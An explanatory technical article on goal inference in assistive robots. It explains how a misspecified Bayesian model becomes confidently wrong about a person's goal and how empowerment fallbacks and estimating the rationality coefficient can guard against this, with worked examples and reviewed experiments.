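# Detecting a confidently wrong guess about a person's goal and returning to goal-agnostic help

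## Two kinds of assistant and the rule that switches between them

An assistive agent is a robot or program that works alongside a person to make their task easier. Some share a workspace with the person, like a robot that clears objects off a path. Others share control of a machine with the person, like software that steadies a remotely operated arm, an arrangement roboticists call shared autonomy. In most of these settings, the person knows the goal and the assistant does not. The usual mathematical model of this problem is the assistance game, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe as collaboration under asymmetric information, where the robot has to infer the human's goal by observing and interacting.

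An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal can guess it from their behaviour and work towards the guess, or it can leave the goal open and increase what the person is able to do, so that they can reach their goal on their own. Guessing is faster when the guess is right. Goal-agnostic help is slower, but it involves no guess that could be wrong. An obvious compromise is to guess when the evidence is good and fall back on goal-agnostic help when it is poor. But the assistant usually judges the evidence by its own uncertainty, so it won't fall back when it is certain of a wrong guess.

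A small simulation in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows both kinds of help side by side. A simulated person walks greedily towards a goal cell on a grid with blocks in the way. The blocks are too heavy for the person to move, but the assistant can shift a block into any free cell next to it. The assistant observes the positions of the person and the blocks, but not the goal.

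Du and colleagues focused on two layouts in which the person cannot get out alone, because help matters most there. In the corner layout, the person starts in a corner closed off by two blocks. In the centre layout, four blocks surround the person, one on each side. Each condition ran for 100 trials with randomised goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

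### Guessing the goal

The goal-inferring assistant starts with a list of the goals it can consider, called its hypothesis space. Each goal has a probability, which the assistant revises after every move the person makes. The revised probabilities are the goal posterior.

To revise them, the assistant needs a model of how people choose their actions. The common one is the Boltzmann model, which *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes as widely used in this kind of inference:

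P(action | goal, β) = exp(β · Q(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β · Q(any available action, goal))

Q is a score for how well an action serves a goal. In the *NIPE* paper, it is the negative of the cost of reaching the goal through that action, so lower-cost routes score higher. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) bases the score on the person's distance from the goal, which suits a grid well because steps that bring the person closer are more probable. The denominator sums over all the actions open to the person so that the probabilities add up to one.

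The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the modelled person favours actions that serve the goal. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. β is also called the "rationality index" or "inverse temperature". *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) also gives the name "model confidence", which fits when an assistant estimates β from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance.

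Bayes' rule then turns the choice model into an update:

P(goal | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | goal, β) × P(goal | earlier actions)

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor, and the candidate goals are its two ends. A step towards the left end brings that goal one cell closer, while a step away would cost two extra moves in total (the wrong step and the step back). With β = 1, the model gives a leftward step a probability of about 0.88 if the goal is on the left and 0.12 if it is on the right. An assistant that began at 50–50 therefore puts 88% on the left end after one step, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. With β = 0.5 the same three steps yield only 95%. With β = 0 the posterior never moves, because the model treats every step as noise. (These figures are arithmetic from the formula. They are not data from the grid experiment.)

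It is unclear whether Du and colleagues used exactly this update. They write that the assistant keeps a distribution over candidate goals and updates it after each human action, but their published description of the experiment gives no formula. On NeurIPS's review page for *AvE* (2020), one reviewer asked how exactly the baseline performs the update. The Boltzmann model is the natural interpretation, since the paper discusses people who act "noisy-rationally".

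To turn the posterior into help, the assistant can choose the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the candidate goals in proportion to their probabilities, as in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). At 50–50, an action that serves both ends of the corridor beats one that serves a single end. At 98–2, the unlikely end barely counts unless the cost of missing it is very large. A goal outside the hypothesis space has no weight, so the assistant can make it unreachable without changing the expected cost.

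This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assistant's model of the person and the actual person. According to Du and colleagues, it can arise when people do not behave as the choice model expects or when the candidate set is incorrect. Either can leave the assistant with a confidently wrong posterior, one that puts nearly all its probability on a goal the person does not have.

### Widening what the person can do

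The second assistant in the grid has no candidate goals. It tries to raise the person's empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 and that Du and colleagues write as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of T actions by the person, S is the state at the end of that sequence, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is large when different action sequences lead to many different end states. The second term subtracts noise, the unpredictability that remains once the actions are known. The difference is how much information the person's actions carry about the end state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences. The distribution is used only to measure the state, and the person doesn't have to act according to it.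 This maximum is the channel capacity of a communication line, where the environment is the line, the actions are the message sent and the end state is the message received.

In a grid without noise the second term is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. A person who can only stay put has one reachable state and an empowerment of log 1 = 0. If the assistant opens a way to eight states, empowerment rises to 3 bits. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct states in which the person and the blocks ended up. The assistant assumed nothing about the person except that they could step into any adjacent free cell.

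To make an assistant act on this measure, they add it to the reward in reinforcement learning:

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original covers general matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets how much the person's empowerment counts beside them.

More options do not always mean more empowerment, as another example in *AvE* shows. A robot controls four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals mistakenly settles on B. A robot that raises empowerment opens B and C but leaves A and D shut, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening either would not let the person reach anywhere new. This robot lets the person go through C without representing C as a goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls empowerment a goal-agnostic measure in this sense.

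### What happened in the grid

The table shows the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the mean number of steps in brackets. The means exclude failed trials.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
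| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference is the better method when the person's true goal is on its short list of candidates. In that case it never fails, and in the centre layout it takes 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. When the true goal is missing from the list, goal inference succeeds 92% of the time in the corner layout and 55% in the centre. The empowerment assistant, which has no list, succeeds every time in both.

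In every failure, the assistant moves a block onto the true goal. The person walks up to the block, cannot enter the cell and waits beside it. Because the person has stopped moving, the assistant gets no new evidence about the goal, its posterior doesn't change, and it has no reason to move the block again. Du and colleagues call this an infinite loop, which ends only when the trial times out at step 1,000.

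Two features of the simulation help to produce the loop. The simulated person has no way to object, since they cannot push the block, wave, or take the controls, and the assistant learns nothing from their waiting. A human onlooker would learn a fair amount from seeing someone stand next to a block and go nowhere, and an inference method that modelled standing still as a choice could in principle learn from it too. The very short routes probably matter as well. When the assistant knows the goal, the person reaches it from the centre in fewer than two steps on average, which suggests that many goals were only a cell or two away, where a displaced block tends to land.

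In the third row of the table, every cell is a candidate, so the list must include the true goal. Yet the success rates (90% and 50%) are slightly worse than when the true goal is missing from a list of two. The assistant can evidently fail even when its hypothesis space includes the true goal. Du and colleagues likewise write that the failure occurs when the assistant is "mistaken or uncertain" about the goal. An assistant that spreads its probability thinly over the whole grid can drop a block on the right cell because it doesn't know which cell is the goal.

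They do not report the posterior at the moment each block came down. The experiment therefore shows that a missing goal greatly reduces success, but not how confident the assistant was when it went wrong. That confidence matters a lot for a safeguard that responds to uncertainty. Such a safeguard could plausibly have prevented many of the failures in the third row, where the probability could be spread over a whole grid, but it would have done nothing for a failure in the second row if the posterior was already concentrated on one of the two wrong candidates.

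As a way out of the loop, Du and colleagues suggest that the failures of goal inference could "easily be resolved by switching to the empowerment method". The person is standing next to a block, and moving it away would increase the number of states they can reach. An assistant that raises empowerment would therefore move the block and free the goal without knowing what the goal is. Blocking the person lowers empowerment, so the assistant also has a reason not to block them in the first place, as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain on the project page for *AvE*.

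The argument is persuasive for this grid, but it remains a prediction because they did not run the switch. They present it as a direction for hybrid methods and do not say what would trigger it. In the simulation, the assistant cannot see that a block is sitting on the goal, although the experimenter can.

### Why empowerment is a fallback and not the default

An assistant still has reason to consider goals despite the two scores of 100%, partly for speed and partly because those scores come from an easy task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeats the grid experiment with 5, 7 and 10 blocks as well as the original 2. Du and colleagues' empowerment method does well with 2 blocks but worse than a randomly acting assistant on the harder versions, where the goal-inference baseline also fails. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the empowerment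 method scored 5.13, against 69.26 for random actions. The paper's own method, which learns to estimate a related quantity from experience, scored 91.33 there, so the problem seems to be more with how the assistant estimates empowerment than with the idea of raising it.

Other objections concern the idea itself. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that some goals reduce a person's options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, but an assistant should not hinder them from having one for that reason. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* finds that helping one user can disempower a bystander. Du and colleagues had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Adding an easily computed proxy for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. When the researchers set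 the proxy's weight, c_emp, too high, however, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

So there is a good case for pursuing the inferred goal when the inference is sound, with empowerment as a fallback. Under this empowerment fallback, the assistant raises the person's empowerment whenever it has reason not to trust its inference. Some existing systems already switch between goal-agnostic and goal-specific help as their uncertainty changes, including the household assistant in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023).

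### Switching on uncertainty

An uncertainty-based switching rule uses the fallback only while the goal posterior is spread over several goals. Two measures of this spread are in common use.

One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the posterior over goals, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 (all probability on one goal) to 1 (all goals equally likely). *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to control a robot arm. An operator steers the arm with a joystick towards one of six items in a bin, and the system infers which item from the joystick and the operator's gaze. The controller gives a weight equal to the normalised entropy to following the operator's commanded position, and a weight of one minus that entropy to moving towards the likely goals. If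 one item has 90% of the probability and the other five share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is about 0.27, so moving towards the likely goals has a weight of about 0.73.

The arrangement works well in the conditions tested. Twenty participants retrieved an item in 4.40 seconds on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds for two methods that decide by distance, and the inference passed 90% confidence after an average of 2.60 seconds. The results are limited for the present problem because the system responds to high entropy by returning control to the operator, without starting any empowerment-based help, and because the paper's problem statement assumes that the operator's goal is one of the candidates.

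The other number is simply the probability of the leading goal. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) the robot's share of control grows with its highest confidence in any one intent. The share stops at 0.8, so the person always keeps some influence over the motion. For an assistant with an empowerment fallback, either number gives a rule of the same form:

use the fallback while normalised entropy > h, or while the top probability < p

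The designer chooses the threshold h or p. Both tests depend only on how the probability is divided among the candidates, and those probabilities add up to one even when every candidate describes the person badly. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) raises this objection to the top-probability rule, noting that one intent can look much better than the rest and the robot then wrongly assists with it.

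Such a rule can fail in the grid when neither of the two candidate goals is the true one. While the posterior is near 50–50, the fallback is on, and the assistant clears blocks without favouring any cell. Then a few of the person's steps happen to fit one candidate better, and the posterior shifts to 98–2. The normalised entropy falls to 0.14, so the rule turns the fallback off, and the assistant starts working towards a goal the person does not have. If it then places a block on the person's real goal, the person stops, no new evidence arrives, and the entropy stays at 0.14 for the rest of the trial. The assistant could free the person by raising empowerment, but the rule keeps the fallback off.

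When the posterior is certain and wrong, the assistant needs a signal other than the posterior's spread to return to the fallback. This signal has to come from an estimate of β that falls when no goal explains the person's behaviour, from a direct test of whether any candidate goal fits, or from the person's own attempts to correct the assistant. It must arrive before the block lands on the goal, or at least while the person can still get the block moved.

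## How an assistant becomes certain of the wrong goal

In the grid, an assistant that considers only two goals, both wrong, can reach a posterior of 98% on one and 2% on the other. It could reach the same posterior if the favoured goal were right. A smaller example shows where this certainty comes from.

A person in a room can move towards A, B or C at each step. The assistant's hypothesis space contains only A and B, but the person wants C and moves towards it every time. C is roughly on A's side of the room, so a step towards C would neither help nor hurt if the goal were A, but would set the person back if the goal were B. The table gives the value of each move under each goal and the resulting probabilities under the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

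| Move towards | Value if goal is A | Value if goal is B | Probability if goal is A | Probability if goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.665 | 0.107 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.787 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.245 | 0.107 |

(The values stay the same at every step, which is a simplification, since distances change as someone walks.)

Each move towards C multiplies the odds on A by 0.245/0.107, or about 2.3. An assistant that starts at 50–50 puts 70% on A after one move, 84% after two, 92% after three and 96.5% after four. After ten moves its posterior is confidently wrong, with 99.98% on A even though the person has not taken any steps towards A. If the assistant uses the empowerment fallback only while its top probability is below 95%, it stops using the fallback at the fourth move and does not return to it.

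### Relative fit and absolute fit

The argument that this will happen rests on three premises:

1. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Probabilities of 0.245 and 0.107 lead to the same posterior as 0.00245 and 0.00107 would, because only their ratio matters.
2. Normalising hides how badly all the candidates fit. To make the posterior add up to one, the assistant divides by the total probability that its candidates gave to the person's moves. A very small total is a sign that something is wrong, but the division discards it.
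3. Small differences in fit multiply with every observation. A ratio of 2.3 per move grows to about 4,100 after ten moves. Even with a ratio of 1.1, the better candidate would pass 95% after 31 moves.

A posterior near 1 therefore means that the leading candidate explains the person's behaviour much better than the other candidates do. The posterior measures only this relative fit, not absolute fit, which is how well a candidate explains the behaviour on its own. The switching rule stays off however poor the absolute fit is. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, draw the same distinction for robots that learn objectives from people. They argue that a robot that tracks its uncertainty still treats human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without considering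 whether any of them is.

In the example, goal A fits the behaviour very poorly in absolute terms. Someone who chose among the three moves at random would move towards C a third of the time, which is more often than the model predicts for a person who wants A. Ten moves towards C are therefore 22 times more likely under random choice than under goal A. Under goal A, the model gives ten moves towards A a probability of 1.7%, and ten moves towards C a probability of about one in 1.3 million. The posterior on A is above 99.9% after either sequence.

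A missing goal defeats the switching rule only when one of the wrong candidates fits better than the other. If a step towards C were equally bad for A and B, the posterior would stay at 50–50 and the fallback would stay on, as a designer would want. However, an exact tie seems unlikely in a real room.

### Errors that look similar

An uncertain posterior can also lead to bad help, as it did in the grid, but the switching rule can respond to it.

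A bad prior includes the true goal but gives it little probability and puts too much on a wrong one. More data will correct this. If the assistant begins with 90% on B and the person moves towards A, the probability of A reaches 96% after three moves. But the task may end before there is enough data. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a block-building example with two possible target shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the true shape and one of two equally good moves for the wrong one. Placing it there at most doubles the odds on the true shape. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, the odds stay below even, and nothing the person does can stop the robot from building the wrong structure.

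When a person changes goals midway, the assistant is left certain of the old one. If the person takes four steps towards A and then decides on B, which is also on the list, the assistant still rates A as more likely for the next three moves, and B overtakes it on the fourth. After ten steps towards A, B would need nine moves to overtake. The delay grows with the length of the earlier history, so an update that assumes one fixed goal works badly in long sessions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) still lists goal changes during interaction as future work.

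Finally, the person may pursue a listed goal clumsily. If someone wants A but often steps the wrong way, their behaviour fits A poorly in absolute terms, yet the assistant is right to help with A. It is hard to tell from a few moves whether a person is clumsy or has a goal that isn't on the list. Bobu and colleagues warn that when some hypothesis explains a person's input fairly well, a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise in that input.

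For software agents built on language models, *GIST-CMTF* (2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong tool for a known goal from "wrong-goal execution", in which the agent follows a coherent plan for an objective the user did not intend. The paper attributes wrong-goal execution to committing to a goal too early. Checking whether the agent's steps make sense would not reveal the error, because they do make sense for the wrong objective.

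### Where the posterior ends up

The example is a case of a general result in statistics. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a candidate's predictions are from what the person actually does:

D(person ‖ goal) = Σ P(action | person) · log [P(action | person) / P(action | goal)]

For a person who always moves towards C, the sum has a single term. With natural logarithms, it is 1.41 for goal A and 2.24 for goal B. The log-odds on A grow by the difference, 0.83, with each move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of 2.3. The posterior concentrates on A because A has the smaller divergence, and it would do so at the same speed if both divergences were ten units larger.

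Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that a misspecified posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Their main theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the smallest divergence is finite. The second assumption means the closest candidate must give some probability to everything the person does, as the Boltzmann model does at any finite β. The theorem also requires enough prior probability near the closest candidate and a limit on the model's complexity. A short list of goals, each with some prior probability, meets both conditions, which matter more for richer models. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption about the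 prior's support is not enough.

The posterior need not settle on one candidate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the probability ends up within a set that may contain several candidates and may never converge to a fixed division among them. If A and B were equally close to a person whose steps varied, the log-odds between them would follow a random walk. The assistant could then become nearly certain of A, and later nearly certain of B, even though the person hadn't changed. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without assuming that the model is correct.

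An assistant most obviously breaks the assumption of independence, since a person's next step depends on where they are standing. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, establishes sufficient conditions for convergence when observations depend on one another and every hypothesis is wrong. The assistant's help also changes the behaviour it is learning from, which is a harder problem. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners who act on their beliefs, and note that the learners' actions sometimes never converge. The basic theorem therefore describes an assistant that is still watching better than one that has begun moving blocks.

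### An experiment with the true goal removed

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what goal-recognition programs do when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. A simulated agent travelled around an obstacle towards one of two goals. The researchers deleted that goal from the list and left the other, along with two distractors away from the agent's path. The table shows the probability each program assigned to its leading candidate at the final step, across 200 episodes.

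| Program | Mean top probability | Episodes with at least 0.9 on one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint recogniser with one Kalman filter per goal | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simple rule based on distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD, which learns how agents move from examples | 0.80 | 3% |

The waypoint recogniser was fully certain of a wrong goal in every episode, so a switching rule with a threshold of 0.9 would never have used the fallback at that point. With WoRD, the same rule would have used it in 97% of episodes. How an assistant models movement therefore matters a lot, and a missing goal does not have to lead to near-certainty within the length of a task. WoRD still assigned 80% probability to a wrong goal on average, so the protection depends on a fairly strict threshold. The programs in this test only observed, and the setting was a small simulated world.

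WoRD also does better when the true goal is on the list. Cars on a roundabout follow the same arc before they turn off, and a neural-network classifier gave a wrong exit at least 92% probability at 48% of the moments tested, compared with 14% for WoRD. When the car turns off, it gives the program evidence for an exit already on its list, which can't happen when the true goal is missing.

### When the model of the person is wrong

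An assistant can have the right goal among its candidates and still misread the person because its model of how the person chooses actions is wrong. Most work on this problem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a score for outcomes or actions) from behaviour. A goal is a simple kind of reward function.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who goes to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they consider. Under the Boltzmann model, a person would take that route only if the distant reward were not much better, so an assistant using the model underestimates how much the person values it. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality.

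Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic result on how much a small error in the model of a person affects the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by KL divergence and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The pessimistic result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any data set, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose inferred reward is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance. The construction is contrived, since it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

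Their optimistic result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity, with a constant c:

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

Roughly, if an action becomes less appealing as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but their experiments mostly support the optimistic view. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who misjudged how the environment works, and they trained a program to imitate ten people playing a lunar-landing game. The reward error fell as the assumed model came closer to these players' behaviour.

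In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the less reassuring conclusion that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They use a measure based on how reward functions rank behaviours, because two functions can be close in squared distance and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best.

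Both analyses assume that the true reward is among those the learner can consider. Hong and colleagues' bound therefore offers little assurance when the person's goal is missing from that set. Even with a better choice model, the assistant can't infer C if C is not among the goals it considers.

### A larger goal set, a flatter prior, a higher threshold

Adding C to the assistant's list of goals fixes the example completely. If moves towards C have a value of 1 and other moves have a value of −1, the assistant puts 99% on C after four moves. But the designer has to know which goals to add, and extra goals can make the assistant's guesses worse. When Anschel and Keren kept the true goal and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, and the share of moments at which it was confidently wrong rose from zero to 30%.

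*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes making every possible state a goal, to avoid the distortions of a hand-written list. This may not be enough for an assistant that infers goals, since the one Du and colleagues tested still blocked goals even when every cell was a candidate goal. People care about how something happens as well as where it ends. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table, but the robot cannot represent distance from the table. They add that a more expressive hypothesis space makes misspecification harder to notice, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input.

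Recent systems use language models to write the list of possible goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) generates 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences and updates them from the person's actions. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a smaller set and eliminates unlikely hypotheses before the Bayesian inference. These lists can cover goals a designer would have missed, but Bayes' rule alone cannot recover a goal the language model leaves out.

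*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) goes further by adding and removing candidate goals as the person acts. Its robot made significantly fewer mistakes than the comparison methods in cooking tasks, which makes this the most promising version of the remedy here. The robot can also ask the person a question, but only when the normalised entropy of its goal probabilities (entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of goals) exceeds the penalty for interrupting. If the language model strongly favours one wrong dish, the entropy is low and the robot won't ask.

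A flatter prior corrects errors that come from the prior. In the block-building example, if the robot starts at 50–50, the person's sideways block raises the probability of the true shape to two-thirds, and the robot builds the right structure. But the assistant choosing between A and B already starts at 50–50 and still goes wrong. Even a prior with 90% on B only delays its certainty in A from the fourth move to the seventh. Whether a prior is flat also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that some goals have many more variations than others. For example, a flat prior over nine pasta dishes and one soup puts 90% on pasta.

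A higher certainty threshold keeps the fallback on for longer. In the example, the posterior on A passes 99% at the sixth move, 99.9% at the ninth and 99.99% at the twelfth. Lowering the fixed β has a similar effect. At β = 0.5, the posterior passes 95% at the eighth move instead of the fourth. In a task of only a few moves, this delay could prevent the harm. In a longer task, the fallback still turns off, and the higher threshold also delays help that would have been right. If a person really wants A and walks straight towards it, the posterior passes 95% after two moves but takes six to pass 99.99%.

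## Estimating the rationality coefficient while the person acts

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 only delays the assistant's certainty that the goal is A, because with a fixed β the assistant learns as much from the hundredth puzzling move as from the first. The assistant could instead estimate β from the person's behaviour and update the estimate after every move. If the moves look random under every candidate goal, the estimate falls, and the assistant stops treating them as strong evidence for any goal.

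### From rationality to model confidence

β usually describes the person, but Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it to describe the model instead.

Fisac and colleagues designed their method for a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. The quadcopter predicts the person's path by assuming they will take the most direct route to a known goal. If the person walks around a coffee spill that the quadcopter doesn't know about, the detour looks irrational under this model, although it is sensible. The same happens when the person walks to a place missing from the quadcopter's list of goals. The researchers therefore treat a low rationality coefficient, β, as a sign that the model explains the person poorly, and they call β the model confidence.

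Their score for an action is

Q(action, goal) = −(length of the step) − (distance left to the goal after the step)

A one-metre step straight towards the goal adds nothing to the total length of the person's route, while a one-metre step directly away from it adds two metres. At β = 10, the model makes the step away about 485 million times less likely than the step towards the goal. At β = 0.05, the step away is only about 10% less likely, so almost anything the person does is compatible with the model.

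### Updating β after each action

The quadcopter doesn't commit to one value of β. It keeps a probability for each of several values and works as follows:

1. It starts with about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. A finer grid would slow down an update that has to run in real time.
2. After each action, it applies Bayes' rule to β in the same way as an assistant applies it to goals:

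   P(β | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | goal, β) × P(β | earlier actions)

3. Before the next action, it moves these probabilities slightly back towards equality, which gradually discounts old evidence.
4. It predicts where the person could go under each β and averages the predictions in proportion to the probabilities.

The planner then rejects any point on the quadcopter's path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%. When low values of β are probable, the person's predicted positions spread out and the quadcopter changes its route. The quadcopter never raises an alarm or infers that the person has an unknown goal.

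The third step matters because a model can fit well for a while and then stop fitting. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, give an explicit formula for a smoothing step of this kind:

belief before the next action = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief

Suppose β is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the assistant assumes the goal is A. The person makes ten moves towards A, then turns and heads for C. Without smoothing, β = 0 becomes the more likely value after 23 moves towards C. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, this takes six moves. But smoothing also limits how sure the assistant can become that its model is failing. However long the person keeps moving towards C, the probability of β = 0 levels off at about 88%, so if the designer sets the threshold for distrusting the model at 95%, it will never be reached.

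The same remedy shortens the delay after a person changes goals. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that this delay can grow without bound in the standard Bayesian form of shared autonomy. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, avoids this by assuming a 10% chance at every step that the user has changed goals.

When the goal is also unknown, the assistant can keep one probability for every combination of goal and β:

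P(goal, β | all actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | goal, β) × P(goal, β | earlier actions)

With ten values of β and five goals, the joint table holds 50 probabilities. The assistant finds the probability of a goal by adding up its ten entries. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* instead estimates a separate β for each goal, which leads to a test of whether any candidate goal fits. If the model has too many parameters for a joint table, Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating the other parameters separately and updating β as if those estimates were correct. They add that the robot could use a fall in model confidence as a signal to re-estimate the other parameters.

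### The walk towards C with β unknown

In the example with candidates A and B and a person who always moves towards C, suppose the assistant now considers two values of β, 0 and 1. It starts by assigning equal probability to the two values of β and equal probability to the two goals.

| Moves towards C | Probability of A, β fixed at 1 | Probability that β = 0 | Probability of A, β estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
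| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 87% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 98% | 51% |

The probability of A peaks at 58% after two moves and then falls. A switching rule that uses the empowerment fallback below 95% would therefore never turn the fallback off, even though the rule and the list of goals are unchanged.

The reason is that at β = 0 every move has a probability of one third whether the person wants A or B, so no observation can separate the two. The overall probability of A is an average over the two values of β:

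0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 99.98% ≈ 51%

The β = 1 part of the model still assigns A a probability close to 1, but after ten moves it has only 2% of the weight.

This protection slows down correct help. If the person really wants A and walks straight towards it, an assistant with β fixed at 1 passes 95% after two moves, while one that estimates β needs five. Three extra moves under the fallback seem minor in a long task, but they could take up most of a short one.

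The protection also depends on the grid including a value of β at or very near zero. If the two values are 0.5 and 1, the assistant puts 98% on A after ten moves towards C, because even at β = 0.5 such a move is better evidence for A than for B. A logarithmic scale cannot include zero, and with 0.05 in its place the probability of A rises slowly, passing 95% after 88 moves. In a long session, the assistant would therefore still need smoothing or some other way to forget earlier moves.

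A low β also returns the goal posterior to the prior, which may not be flat. If the assistant starts with 99% on A, ten moves towards C raise the probability of β = 0 to 96%, but the probability of A stays above 99%. The switching rule would leave the fallback off because the goal posterior is still concentrated on A. An assistant with a strong prior therefore has to monitor β as well as the goal posterior.

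### A test with people walking

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking once in each of three environments, for a total of 48 trajectories. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination, and measured how close it came to the person and how long the flight took. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05, so that the quadcopter relied very little on its model of the person, and with fixing it at 10, so that it kept relying on the model whatever the person did.

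In the environment where the quadcopter's model was complete, the person walked straight to a goal on the quadcopter's list. In another, they had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked to two goals on the list and then back to the start, which was not on it.

| Environment | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
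| Unmodelled obstacle | Larger with estimated β than with either fixed value | Shorter with estimated β than with either fixed value |
| Unmodelled goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

The coffee spill results are the most encouraging because estimating β made the quadcopter both safer and faster. The quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to the person than the one that estimated β, even though its predictions were the least confident. This may be because a very spread-out prediction puts little probability on any one place, so many points near the person can pass the 1% collision test.

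The case with an unmodelled goal most resembles the problem of the assistant that left out C. With the unmodelled goal, estimating β saved time but did not keep the quadcopter farther from the person. Fisac and colleagues conclude that estimating β gives safer and more efficient paths when there are unmodelled obstacles or goals, but their evidence for greater safety comes from the obstacle case.

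The experiment measured collision avoidance, not assistance. The quadcopter had its own destination, and the recorded people took the same path whatever it did. A vague prediction is useful for keeping out of someone's way, but an assistant with a vague goal posterior still has to decide how to help, and it can change the person's behaviour by moving a block or turning a wheel. The experiment therefore supports using β as a warning that the model fits badly, but it did not test how well an assistant would recover from wrong help.

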